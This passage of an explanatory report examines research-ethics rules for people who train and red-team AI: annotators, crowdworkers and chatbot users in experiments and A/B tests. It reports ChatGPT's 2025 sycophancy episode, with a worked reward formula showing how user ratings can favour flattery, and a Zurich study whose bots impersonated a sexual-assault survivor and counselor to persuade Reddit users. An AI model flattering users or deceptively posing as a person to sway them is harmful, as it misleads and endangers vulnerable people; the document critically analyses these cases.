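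Neither remedy changes who has to follow the Common Rule. The rule generally doesn't cover private developers, so they can collect conversations, analyze red-teamers and keep everything in-house without needing a loophole.

### One red-teaming job under different rules

Kaushik and colleagues discuss a 2020 project that paid crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, so that its developers could train a safer one. Suppose a university hires 200 people for a similar job, and each spends three hours baiting a chatbot with insults and leading questions. The researchers keep a code for each person but no names. The table applies Kaushik and colleagues' reading of the rule to this example, changing one feature at a time.

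| What the researchers do with the conversations | Are the workers human subjects? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Train a safer chatbot | Probably not | The information comes from the workers but is not about them |
| Pay a random half a bonus for each unsafe reply, and compare the groups | Yes | The study is about how incentives change people's behavior |
| Ask for age and gender, and analyze who writes the worst abuse | Yes | The findings are about the workers |
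| Train the chatbot, then publish the conversations with the codes | Probably not now, but yes if the rule covered "releases" | Others could use the data to study the workers |
| Train the chatbot, then publish the conversations with names | Yes | The names make it identifiable private information |

In every row, Loyola would probably count the workers as human subjects if the researchers meant to publish. The Common Rule would not apply to any of these activities if a private company in California did them with its own money. A company in Maryland would get roughly the same answers as Loyola if its project counted as research.

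The bonus experiment would also have trouble qualifying as a benign intervention, because the researchers are paying people to elicit something offensive. The study of who writes abuse carries the further risk that someone could link the codes to names and identify a worker as good at writing racist text, when she had only done what she was paid to do.

A project can also move from one row to another. If a graduate student notices halfway through that a dozen workers produce most of the worst conversations and wants to know why, she should go to the IRB before she starts the analysis.

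The worker who helps train the chatbot and the worker whose age and gender the researchers analyze do the same three hours of work and are about equally likely to be upset by it, but ethics review covers only the second. The rule depends on what researchers want to learn, which is a sensible way to separate experiments from jobs but a bad way to find dangerous tasks. Shmueli and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may not need an IRB application even though they put workers at risk. A university could choose to require a risk check for any paid task with disturbing content, whether or not researchers are collecting information about the worker.

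### What US officials have said

SACHRP's 2022 advice mostly concerns people whose photos, posts or medical records end up in training data, but part of it could also help the annotators paid to label that data. The committee asked whether pictures of faces from websites are really "about" the people in them if the researcher only wants to study faces in general. It answered that researchers were never meant to ask this about identifiable private information, and that doing so would needlessly complicate decisions. If that also holds for worker IDs, Shmueli and colleagues are right that a researcher who collects them has human subjects. But the committee did not consider worker IDs, and it did not say that boards should ignore the word "about" when a researcher only interacts with someone and keeps no identifying details.

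An earlier version, which HHS published in July 2022, warned that much AI research complies with the rules without adequately protecting people. It also recommended taking up the committee's work on people who don't meet the definition of a human subject but can still be harmed by research. Annotators of violent text would be a good example.

The committee could only advise, and HHS's *SACHRP Committee* page lists it as terminated on March 31, 2025. The department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees the Common Rule, held an exploratory workshop on AI, documented in *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024), but the workshop wasn't binding either. Kaushik and colleagues had asked OHRP to explain what "about" means, but it does not seem to have done so. Harvard Catalyst's *Federal Guidance*, a list for researchers who use AI in studies with people,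 has only one entry from OHRP, on what IRBs should consider. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described it as an open question whether the rule should apply when researchers reuse private information to develop AI.

The next change may loosen the rule. In September 2026, *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) reported that HHS had given notice of a deregulatory revision that would redefine undue influence over vulnerable subjects. *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards* (butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid, 2026), by two activists, says the revision would also create more exceptions to review. Both accounts come from newsletters that strongly oppose the administration, and the details could change before any rule takes effect. Most annotators are already outside the rule, so more exceptions would make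 little difference to them, but the exceptions could remove some university crowdworkers from it.

### Europe and Britain

European countries have no single equivalent of the Common Rule. Legal requirements for ethics review mostly concern medical research, while universities and public funders require it for many other studies with people. Britain is similar. A private developer that pays annotators in London or Lyon with its own money therefore doesn't usually need an ethics board's approval, just as in California. In May 2026, a forum of EU member states and research organizations updated its guidelines on generative AI in research, but *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026) notes that these are not binding.

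European privacy law covers much more. The GDPR, which Britain kept in a similar form after leaving the EU, applies to companies as well as universities. A worker ID is personal data if the company can link it to a person, even if nobody is studying that person. An annotator in Lyon can therefore demand a copy of the data a platform holds on her, a right that American freelancers often lack.

EU workplace safety law requires employers to assess risks to their workers' health, including their mental health. A salaried annotator in Lyon who reads about torture should therefore get a risk assessment from her employer, though not from an independent board. The GDPR doesn't require anyone to assess whether the material will make an annotator ill, and a freelancer who labels the same passages from home may get no assessment at all.

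## How often is ethics review sought, and what does it change?

The rules often leave it to researchers to decide whether the people who give them feedback need an ethics board's protection. Boards rarely publish their files, so outsiders can't count how many projects they review. Several teams have instead counted how many published papers report an ethics review.

### The counts

Shmueli and colleagues searched the proceedings of three leading language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020. Of 6,776 papers, 703 used crowdworkers directly. Researchers mentioned payment in 122 of those papers and an ethics board's approval or exemption in 14, or 2%. Some researchers may have been following what they learned as students. A Carnegie Mellon course, for example, taught that paid labeling doesn't need an ethics board's approval because it isn't an experiment with human subjects.

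In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) made a similar count for NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading AI conferences. They searched accepted papers for terms such as "Mechanical Turk" and "annotator", then read the matches and kept those whose researchers had collected new data from crowdworkers. For comparison, they also counted papers from AI journals, psychology journals, and CHI, the main conference on how people interact with computers.

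*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) looks specifically at disturbing material, which neither of the previous counts does. It surveyed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages and found 14 papers that reported ethics approval or exemption. Another 27 discussed ethical matters such as anonymity but did not report whether a board had reviewed the project. Only nine discussed the well-being of annotators, participants or researchers. A few papers introduced more than one dataset, so the shares of papers are slightly higher than 14 and nine out of 135.

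*More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (Besançon and Isenberg, 2026) is the newest count, and it comes from a neighboring field, data visualization. It covers all 255 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of that field's main conference. In 189 of them, researchers had collected data or comments from people other than themselves. Either Besançon or Isenberg read each paper, and they compared their results with a chatbot's answers. The chatbot was right in 11 of the 25 cases where it flatly disagreed with the human reader about a 2025 paper.

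| Papers | Number | Report approval or exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing, 2015–2020 (Shmueli and colleagues) | 703 | 14 (2%) |
| ICLR, 2018–2022 (Hawkins and Mittelstadt) | 128 | 6 (5%) |
| NeurIPS, 2018–2021 (Hawkins and Mittelstadt) | 143 | 15 (10%) |
| Hate speech (Wang and colleagues) | 135 datasets | 14 (about 10%) |
| Springer AI journals, 2018–2021 (Hawkins and Mittelstadt) | 275 | 30 (11%) |
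| Visualization, 2024–2025 (Besançon and Isenberg) | 189 | 26 (14%), counting only papers that also report consent |
| CHI, 2022 (Hawkins and Mittelstadt) | 66 | 28 (42%) |
| Springer psychology journals, 2021 (Hawkins and Mittelstadt) | 268 | 193 (72%) |

Part of the gap between AI and psychology comes from what the crowdworkers did. In 95% of the psychology papers, the researchers were studying the crowdworkers' own behavior, which clearly makes them human subjects. Only 22 of the 143 NeurIPS papers studied crowdworkers' behavior, and 10 of those reported a review. Most of the other 121 had people evaluate a model's output, and only five of the 121 reported a review. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if AI researchers read the Common Rule as Kaushik and colleagues do.

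Reporting also differs between fields when the type of task is the same. Springer requires researchers in all its journals to report ethics approval or exemption. Among studies of behavior, 73% of those in its psychology journals complied, compared with 24% in its AI journals. Since the publisher and policy were also the same, the difference probably comes from what editors and reviewers in each field expect.

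### Why silence proves little

None of these figures shows how often a review took place, because what a paper reports about ethics review can differ from what happened. Besançon had helped to investigate a French medical research institute that reported a single approval number in more than 248 papers, on different populations in different countries. The wider investigation led to more than 70 retractions. Others then checked Besançon's own papers and found that some lacked approval details. Publishers and universities investigated and cleared him and his colleagues. They had followed the procedures where any existed but had not reported doing so.

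A missing statement is therefore weak evidence that nobody reviewed a study, and the French case shows that a statement isn't proof of a proper review either. Some statements are too vague to check. Besançon and Isenberg found papers in which participants gave consent "under our IRB protocol", which could mean that a board had approved the study or only that the university has general guidelines. At least two published papers still had "[Redacted]" in place of the board's name, left over from anonymous peer review.

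*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which covers language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025, reports that researchers often leave out annotators' pay, demographics and training. It likewise treats these omissions as a lack of transparency, not as evidence that annotators were unpaid or untrained.

### What conference checklists require

In 2021 NeurIPS began using a checklist to ask researchers for their instructions to participants, the estimated hourly wage, and any risks and IRB approvals. Hawkins and Mittelstadt found that the share of crowdsourcing papers reporting pay rose from 12% in 2020 to 54% in 2021, while the share reporting ethics review rose only from 18% to 19%. A likely reason is that anyone who pays crowdworkers can report a wage, but a researcher who thinks labeling needs no review has no approval to report.

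ICLR instead introduced a code of ethics, under which researchers should assess and report whether work involving people, explicitly including annotators, needs approval. Yet only one of the 40 crowdsourcing papers at its 2021 conference reported an ethics review, and three of 24 did in 2022. General principles seem to have less effect than a direct question, at least for pay.

Even direct questions can produce confusing answers. In three papers from 2026, researchers had people rate text for an AI project, sought no ethics review, and gave three different answers to the NeurIPS question about it:

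- For *MemArena* (2026), three unpaid annotators marked a model's answers as correct, incorrect or refusals. The researchers answered "Yes", then explained that they had not sought a review.
- For *Tiny but Trusted* (2026), volunteers rated a model's explanations of graphs, and the researchers answered "No".
- For *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), annotators judged whether rewritten policies meant the same as the originals. The researchers answered "N/A", because their institution doesn't require review for such hired work.

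All three teams may have been right that they needed no approval, since the material seems harmless. But a count of the "Yes" answers would include a project that no board had seen. A real approval may also protect people other than the annotators. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) answered "Yes" because a board had approved its analysis of clinical notes, and that approval protects the patients.

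An answer of "N/A" can also hide information about pay, because the checklist covers pay in the same question as instructions for crowdworkers and human subjects. *ReasoningShield* (2025), which presents a tool for detecting unsafe reasoning in AI models, answered "N/A" because its human experts were professional annotators who checked the quality of the data. Researchers who adopt Kaushik and colleagues' view that annotators are workers may therefore not report the annotators' wages, although wages matter at least as much to workers as to research subjects.

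The NeurIPS code of ethics sets a pay floor, the minimum wage in the country of the "data collector". If that means the researcher, an American lab would have to pay an annotator in Nairobi at least the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, about five times what Sama's most junior annotators took home. If it means the worker, the Kenyan minimum would be enough. The checklist of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the leading language-processing conferences, instead asks researchers to discuss whether the payment was adequate, how they obtained consent, and whether the study received ethics approval, according to *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026).

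Conferences seldom enforce any of this strictly. The NeurIPS guidelines leave the need for approval to each country and institution, so a paper can truthfully report that it had no approval without breaking a rule. IEEE, the engineering society that publishes the visualization papers, has required statements on ethics review and consent since at least January 2023, yet 163 of the 189 papers that Besançon and Isenberg checked did not meet the requirements. For its 2026 meeting, the visualization conference told reviewers to flag incomplete papers and asked the researchers to add what was missing.

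In 2026, the virtual reality conference IEEE VR went further and made a missing statement grounds for rejection without peer review. Besançon, who helped run the conference, and Isenberg believe that no conference in their field had done this before. The organizers were still lenient in doubtful cases and trusted researchers to describe their institutions' rules accurately. That is understandable, since a conference can't easily learn every university's ethics rules, but it could ask for a copy of the approval letter, at least for studies that expose people to disturbing material.

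### What review changes

Besançon and Isenberg summarize research on clinical trials showing that ethics boards ask for changes, for instance to consent forms and procedures, but that different boards want different things. They also give an example closer to annotation. Besançon and others planned an online study of whether stylized surgical images would upset people less than ordinary ones, and ethics review made them run it in person. A researcher in the room can notice that someone feels faint and stop the session. Besançon and Isenberg say they can't tell whether the change protected anyone.

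Four projects from 2026 show how little the decision to seek review depends on the material alone:

| Project | Material | Ethics review | Protections reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Social Regard* | Potentially toxic posts, some from pro-ISIS accounts | Two separate approvals | Signed consent, $15 an hour |
| Munir and colleagues | Ambiguous hateful posts, plus a chatbot conversation about personal experience | Approved | Consent, 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour, a limit on the conversation's length |
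| Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *GENDIS* | YouTube comments, including misogyny and references to violence | No formal review | Content warning, breaks, a contact for distressing cases |
| Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM* | Prompts and model outputs, some of them simulated attacks | No separate approval | Regular salary, time away from other duties |

Friedman and colleagues sought approval because they thought the texts might harm annotators' mental health. They hired four temporary workers through a staffing agency, and each earned around $2,400 for about 20 hours a week over eight weeks. One of their two approvals came from an "HRPO", which usually means a human research protection office such as the US military's, which checks studies that the Defense Department pays for. If it was the military's office, the funding may explain the second review better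 than the content of the texts does. Most of the team works at SIFT, a Minneapolis company that could probably have avoided outside review if it had used its own money.

Koch and colleagues had a similar reason to worry about their annotators. Each of the nine labeled 3,200 comments, and the three in Nigeria read 734 that at least two of them judged negative about gender. The team had no formal review but offered breaks and someone to contact about distress. Friedman and colleagues mention neither safeguard in their account of their annotation, but they may have offered both without reporting it, just as a paper may leave out an ethics review that took place.

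Several people in Munir and colleagues' study disclosed discrimination or an insecure immigration status. The chatbot stopped after the participant's fifth turn and didn't press people who gave short answers about sensitive subjects. These limits are sensible, but they may have been the team's idea rather than the board's, because the team settled the format of the conversation in pilot rounds.

Gressel and colleagues used members of a related research lab, who did the work in their normal paid hours. Piece rates were therefore not a concern, and the material was mostly mild. But a junior member of a lab may find it harder to refuse a senior researcher's request than a stranger on Prolific would, and an ethics board would probably have asked about that.

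Good pay doesn't depend on review either. *MedFabric* (2026) sought no ethics review, but its annotators of medical text earned $50 an hour and gave consent during a call in which the researchers explained the task. Their pay was more than three times what Friedman and colleagues' annotators got for reading far worse material, presumably because biomedical training is scarce. Four or five projects can't show what review achieves on average. Comparing the plans that researchers submit with the versions that boards approve would be a much better test.

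### What companies have published

Hawkins, who worked at DeepMind at the time, and Mittelstadt found that AI conference papers reported ethics review less often than psychology and CHI papers, whatever kind of institution the researchers came from. They found no clear evidence that the low rates were due to company researchers, whose employers usually don't need an ethics board's approval.

Some companies have set up reviews voluntarily. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, reported in 2022 that an independent ethics committee had reviewed the design and pay of the study behind its chatbot Sparrow. The company also said its policy was to pay at least the local living wage. Meta, then called Facebook, created an internal review process in 2014 after a public outcry over an experiment on users' news feeds. Such reviews mainly cover a company's own research and wouldn't normally extend to a vendor's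 labeling contract.

Developers also publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. In its 2023 card for GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that annotators could opt out of unpleasant tasks, earned a market wage and could report problems. Anthropic commits, in a short passage of its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, to using only crowdwork platforms that pay fairly and follow its wellness standards. The $16 hourly minimum that Anthropic reported to AFP is more useful than a general promise of fair pay, because a worker can compare it with her payslip.

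These are promises about how developers and vendors will treat people, with no data on how they actually treated them, though the same documents give detailed test results for the models. A developer could add how many people labeled disturbing material, how many hours a day they did it, what the lowest-paid of them earned after counting unpaid time, and how many stopped early. Publishing these figures would not reveal anything about its training methods that would help a competitor.

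### Should ethics boards review more of this work?

Ethics review can be slow. In the six-week contracts that Lambert describes, annotators compare answers from a developer's current model. If a board took a month to approve such a project, the developer might have a newer model before annotation began. Shmueli and colleagues note that critics also say excessive bureaucracy hampers low-risk social science, although glaring ethical lapses have been rare since 1974.

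Boards could reduce the delay by approving a type of task once. For example, a board could let a vendor's annotators label violent text for up to two hours a day, with a specified warning and access to a therapist, and review the project again only if the vendor wanted to change those terms. Besançon and Isenberg report that some countries already have blanket approvals for low-risk studies in their field.

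Critics also suspect that boards care more about protecting their institutions from lawsuits than about protecting people. A consent form that lists depression and PTSD as risks informs an annotator, but the vendor's lawyers can also cite it in court if she sues. The Common Rule limits this by forbidding consent forms that make people waive their legal rights. A similar rule would have helped workers on the platform that required them to give up collective legal action.

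Boards' lack of experience with labor problems is harder to fix. They know how to assess a consent form but are less likely to ask about unpaid waiting time or what happens to a worker's account after she refuses a task. They could recruit a former annotator or a labor inspector, since US rules already require at least one member from outside the institution. Even so, a board mostly judges a plan, and the protections OpenAI says it expected for its annotators in Kenya would have looked good on an application form.

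An independent auditor could check what happens after the work starts. At Sama, an auditor could have used task logs to check whether annotators had to read 70 passages a shift or 250, and appointment records to count how many of them saw a therapist alone. The auditor could also interview workers away from their managers. For disturbing material, a quick risk check beforehand and an audit a few weeks later would probably protect people better than sending every labeling project, even the tagging of nouns and verbs, to a full ethics board.

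Audits have their own conflict of interest, because a vendor that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who finds too much. It would be better if the developer paid, a workers' association helped choose the auditor, and the auditor published the results. Freelancers who work at home have no office to inspect, but platforms keep detailed records of what they do. An auditor with access to those records could check whether people who abandoned a disturbing task were paid for their time, and whether the platform offered them less work afterward.

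## Are people who train AI by talking to it research participants?

Annotators know they are paid to work on an AI system, but people who shape a model by talking to it may not know that a developer trains on their chats or compares their reactions with other people's. Paid participants in a university study usually get a consent form and the protection of an ethics board, while ordinary users accept a company's terms when they open an account. Some people have learned only afterward that they were in an experiment.

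### Two studies that asked first

In late 2023, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries what they wanted from AI. All of them joined through Prolific, and they included samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States, chosen to resemble the national population. Participants described their values and how a model should behave, then talked to models from a set of 21. Each person was supposed to have six conversations, two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the first message in each conversation. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they rated highest.

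An ethics committee at the University of Oxford cleared the study, which gave participants clearer terms than most annotators get. The researchers told participants that the models might produce biased or harmful language and that the team would publish the data under numeric codes. Participants could skip demographic questions, stop at any time, and withdraw their data within 14 days.

The terms still had weaknesses. Anyone who stopped partway through one of the two stages got no pay for that stage. The pay was £9 an hour, below Britain's adult minimum wage of £10.42, which was legal because research participants aren't employees. Participants also read that the risks were equivalent to those of using ChatGPT. That may be a little optimistic for someone asked to raise her country's most divisive subject with models that have very different safeguards. An automated filter flagged 1.7% of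 the participants' messages, mostly as harassment, though this doesn't measure how participants felt.

Privacy was probably the bigger risk. The conversations cover abortion, religion and disputes at work, and Kirk and colleagues accept that someone might still identify a participant. They promise to remove a person's data on request, but they can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Researchers are still using the data, for example in *PRISM-X* (2026), which studies models that adapt to individual users. The consent form covered future research, so participants agreed to this, even if few of them could have predicted it.

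OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a study with more obvious psychological risks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers asked Americans to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or open-ended). An outside ethics board approved the plan. Participants explicitly consented to having their conversations analyzed, and OpenAI removed personal information before sending the data to MIT. The consent form and every survey included mental health resources, and the researchers watched for extreme use.

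Every week, participants answered questions about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. On average, they ended the month slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so something else could have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness.

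Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study. Some of the others may have forgotten, since people were excluded if they missed three days in a row. If some left because the conversations upset them, the results understate the harm. Participants received $100 for completing the study, which may have kept some people from leaving when they would have preferred to stop.

For a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations, without people reading them. They did not experiment on those users, partly because, they say, users should know about and opt in to any experiment on emotional well-being. That same spring, OpenAI tested a new personality for ChatGPT on some of its users.

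### How thumbs-ups made ChatGPT flatter people

A developer can train a reward model on users' clicks, as it does on annotators' choices, and combine its predictions with other scores, such as one for accuracy. In a simple version, an answer's total reward is

R = (1 − w) × P + w × U

where P is the main score, U is the predicted user rating, and w is the weight on user ratings. Suppose someone asks about a hopeless business idea. An honest answer scores 0.8 on P and 0.4 on U, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If w is 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If w is 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60, and training makes flattery more likely. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own. But they show how a chatbot can become a flatterer although no user asked for one. Each user only clicked on an answer she liked.

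Something similar happened in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which combined with other changes to weaken the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI tested several candidate versions of ChatGPT in A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product and compare the results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway, and its pre-launch checks did not include a test for such flattery.

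The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. Users soon complained that the chatbot was calling them geniuses, and it told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but not how many used HH.

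The rollback solved only part of the problem, because OpenAI restored a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. These cases don't show that the April update caused anyone's illness, and Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents are suing the company, died two weeks before the update came out.

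OpenAI said it would test for flattery, let personality problems block a launch, and sometimes try new versions first on users who opt in. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In August it released GPT-5, which was less validating and, according to outside psychiatrists, safer. By October the head of ChatGPT had warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company with that goal will find it hard to reject a version because people like it too much.

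### What users agree to

Users of the main chatbots can usually stop developers from training on their chats, but they often have to find a setting first. OpenAI's rules as of the second half of 2026 are in *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The Claude column is based on Anthropic's privacy pages, and the Gemini column is based on notices from Google (2025, 2026).

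| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on personal accounts | On by default | If the user allows it | On by default for adults, as of March 2025 |
| What the company may still use after a user opts out | The whole conversation if she rates an answer; some cybersecurity sessions | Feedback she sends; chats flagged for safety review | Feedback she sends; anonymized data from her chats |
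| Minors | A parent may control the setting on a linked teen account | Accounts are for adults | Off unless the teenager turns it on, as of March 2025 |

Anthropic's rule seems the strictest, but when the company introduced a choice about training in 2025, it showed existing users a switch already set to allow it. If users allow training, Anthropic keeps their chats for five years.

Users can most easily share more than they intended by clicking the thumbs button. Suppose a woman has turned off training in ChatGPT and spends an hour telling it about her divorce. If she clicks thumbs-down because it got a date wrong, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. OpenAI could fix this by putting a short notice beside the button or letting users send only the answer they are rating.

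People may also read the chats. Google uses human reviewers, some from outside companies, to read and annotate conversations with Gemini. An annotator may therefore have to read a user's description of abuse, even though neither of them chose this.

These terms are closer to notice with a right to object than to informed consent. That seems good enough when someone gives a recipe a thumbs-up, but less so when the user is a teenager. US rules on research with children generally require a parent's permission beforehand. To keep a child's chats out of ChatGPT's training data, a parent may have to link their accounts and switch training off.

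### Three experiments that caused an outcry

Facebook, the mental health service Koko and researchers at the University of Zurich angered people by experimenting on them online, but differed in what they disclosed and who reviewed their plans.

| | Facebook | Koko | University of Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | One week in January 2012 | A few days, made public in January 2023 | Four months, made public in April 2025 |
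| What people received | News feeds with fewer positive or fewer negative posts | Support messages written with GPT-3's help | Arguments from bots posing as people |
| What they knew | Only the general terms of use | That a bot had helped, according to the founder | Nothing |
| Ethics review | Cornell decided that it didn't need to review the study | None | A university committee gave nonbinding advice |
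| Outcome | The journal published an expression of concern | Koko stopped using the feature | The lead researcher got a warning, and the team dropped publication |

Facebook tested whether emotions spread through its news feed. *Emotional Contagion*, from the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, explains that people who saw fewer negative posts then used more positive words and fewer negative ones. The effect was tiny, but critics objected that nobody had agreed to take part. The privacy group EPIC notes that the researchers counted acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent.

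Two of the three researchers had ties to Cornell University. *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* quotes Cornell's explanation that its professor had seen only results, not the data, and so was not directly engaged in human research. Splitting the work this way let a study with a university researcher avoid review, as in the loopholes that Kaushik and colleagues describe. In its *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), the journal expressed concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out, but it did not retract the paper.

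Koko let people in distress receive messages from other users. During its test, those helpers could ask GPT-3 for a draft, then edit, send or reject it. About 4,000 people received support. Koko's co-founder Rob Morris told Gizmodo that people had sent 30,000 messages this way, and that Koko ended the test because it felt "sterile". According to Gizmodo Australia, Morris told reporters that new users had learned about the bot when they joined and that each message was labeled. If so, the experiment wasn't really secret, though labeling a message is not the same as asking for permission.

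Morris also argued that Koko had only explored a product feature, and that a university could have treated the same study as exempt, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology. It is doubtful that the study would have been exempt, because the exemption that fits best, for benign behavioral interventions, covers only adults, and most of Koko's users are adolescents, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Morris later said that the company's clinical advisory board would discuss when future experiments should go to an ethics board.

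The Zurich researchers had their plan reviewed, yet theirs was the least defensible of the three experiments. They secretly put AI bots into r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The bots posted 1,783 comments, The Decoder reports. One bot posed as a survivor of sexual assault and another as a trauma counselor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers also falsely told the AI that the forum's users had given informed consent, according to iAfrica.

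A spokesperson told 404 Media that the ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. The forum's moderators say that the researchers later began tailoring arguments to individual users without a new review. The team reported in a draft paper that the bots were three to six times as persuasive as human commenters. This finding is useful because propagandists could use such bots too. But OpenAI had already studied persuasion with a simulated version of the forum, and the Zurich team could have recruited volunteers for a closed forum.

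Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but warned the lead researcher. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The committee now plans stricter reviews and wants researchers to coordinate with online communities before experimenting on them.

### Why should only research need consent?

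Suppose a university team and a company's product team each give a warmer chatbot to half of 100,000 users for a month. The university team wants to publish a paper about loneliness, and the product team wants to choose the next default personality. The users go through the same thing, but normally only the university team has to ask an ethics board for approval, and the board will probably require consent.

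Defenders of A/B testing point out that the company could give everyone the warmer version without testing it first. Testing it on half of them exposes fewer people and shows the company whether it works. Objecting to the test but not to the launch, which the bioethicist Michelle Meyer calls the "A/B illusion", seems odd. And if only published studies need consent, companies have a reason to keep their results secret. Facebook might never have faced criticism if it had not published its paper.

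Consent would also be impractical for most tests. Companies constantly test small changes, such as shorter answers or a different menu. Users who had to approve each one would soon click "yes" without reading. People who agreed might also differ from those who refused, so a test could miss problems that mainly affect the second group.

These are good arguments for leaving most product tests alone, but they are weaker for a test like the one OpenAI ran on HH. The comparison with an immediate launch assumes that the company is allowed to launch either version without asking users. If a version might harm people, the company should test it on volunteers who know about the risk and wait for the results before launching it.

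A test protects users only if it measures harm. OpenAI looked at which answers people preferred and how often they came back, so someone who was becoming dependent on the chatbot would have counted as a success. Averages also hide rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test with 100,000 users, that is about 70 people, or 35 in each half. Even if the warmer chatbot made all 35 in its half much worse, the average rating would hardly change.

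Consent is at least as important when the purpose is commercial. Research ethics requires consent partly because researchers have goals other than the subject's welfare, and a company that wants more daily users has at least as strong a conflict of interest. Its defenders can reply that unhappy customers leave, but that applies only to people who find the AI's flattery annoying, and the people most at risk are those who enjoy it and stay.

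Consent rules for chatbot tests should therefore depend on the risk to users, regardless of who runs the test or why. A general notice and a way to opt out would be enough for a new menu. If a company or university wants to change how attached people feel to a chatbot, or to influence their beliefs or mood, it should recruit volunteers, get an outside review, and measure their well-being as Fang and colleagues did. Phang and colleagues, whose lead researcher works at OpenAI, have already set out a principle close to this.

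Companies would object that almost any change to a chatbot's tone could affect someone's mood. Some users felt they had lost a friend when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and it would be absurd to make OpenAI get their consent before withdrawing a version that might be hurting people. A workable rule would let companies make urgent fixes without consent, but require them to test a new version on volunteers first if it is meant to be more emotionally engaging or if their own testers think something is wrong with it. OpenAI's testers had raised such a concern about HH before its launch, so OpenAI would have had to test it on volunteers first.

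## How well can simulated people stand in for real ones?

Instead of recruiting volunteers to try a new chatbot, a developer can have another model play the user. Models can also stand in for annotators who compare answers, red-teamers who attack a model, and survey respondents. These simulated humans are cheap and don't need counseling, but they are only useful if they behave enough like the people they replace. How closely they do depends on the job. Good models now apply a clear written rule about as consistently as careful people do, but they are much worse at predicting what a minority group thinks or how an annoyed customer behaves.

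### Model raters

In 2022 Anthropic showed that a model could take over part of the annotators' role in RLHF, using a method it called Constitutional AI. The company wrote a list of principles, the "constitution". A model answered harmful requests, criticized each answer in light of one of the principles and rewrote it, and Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that better fit a principle. Those choices replaced annotators' choices about harmfulness in training the reward model. Researchers call this second step reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). People still compared answers for helpfulness.

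A model judge can also report how sure it is. Suppose it gives answer A an 80% chance of being better than answer B. The reward model's loss is then

−0.8 log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.2 log σ(r(B) − r(A))

This is smallest when A's score is about 1.39 higher than B's, because σ(1.39) is 0.8. A single click from an annotator sets no target for the gap and just pushes the two scores apart. The judge's uncertainty is therefore useful, provided that the judge is right about 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 80%.

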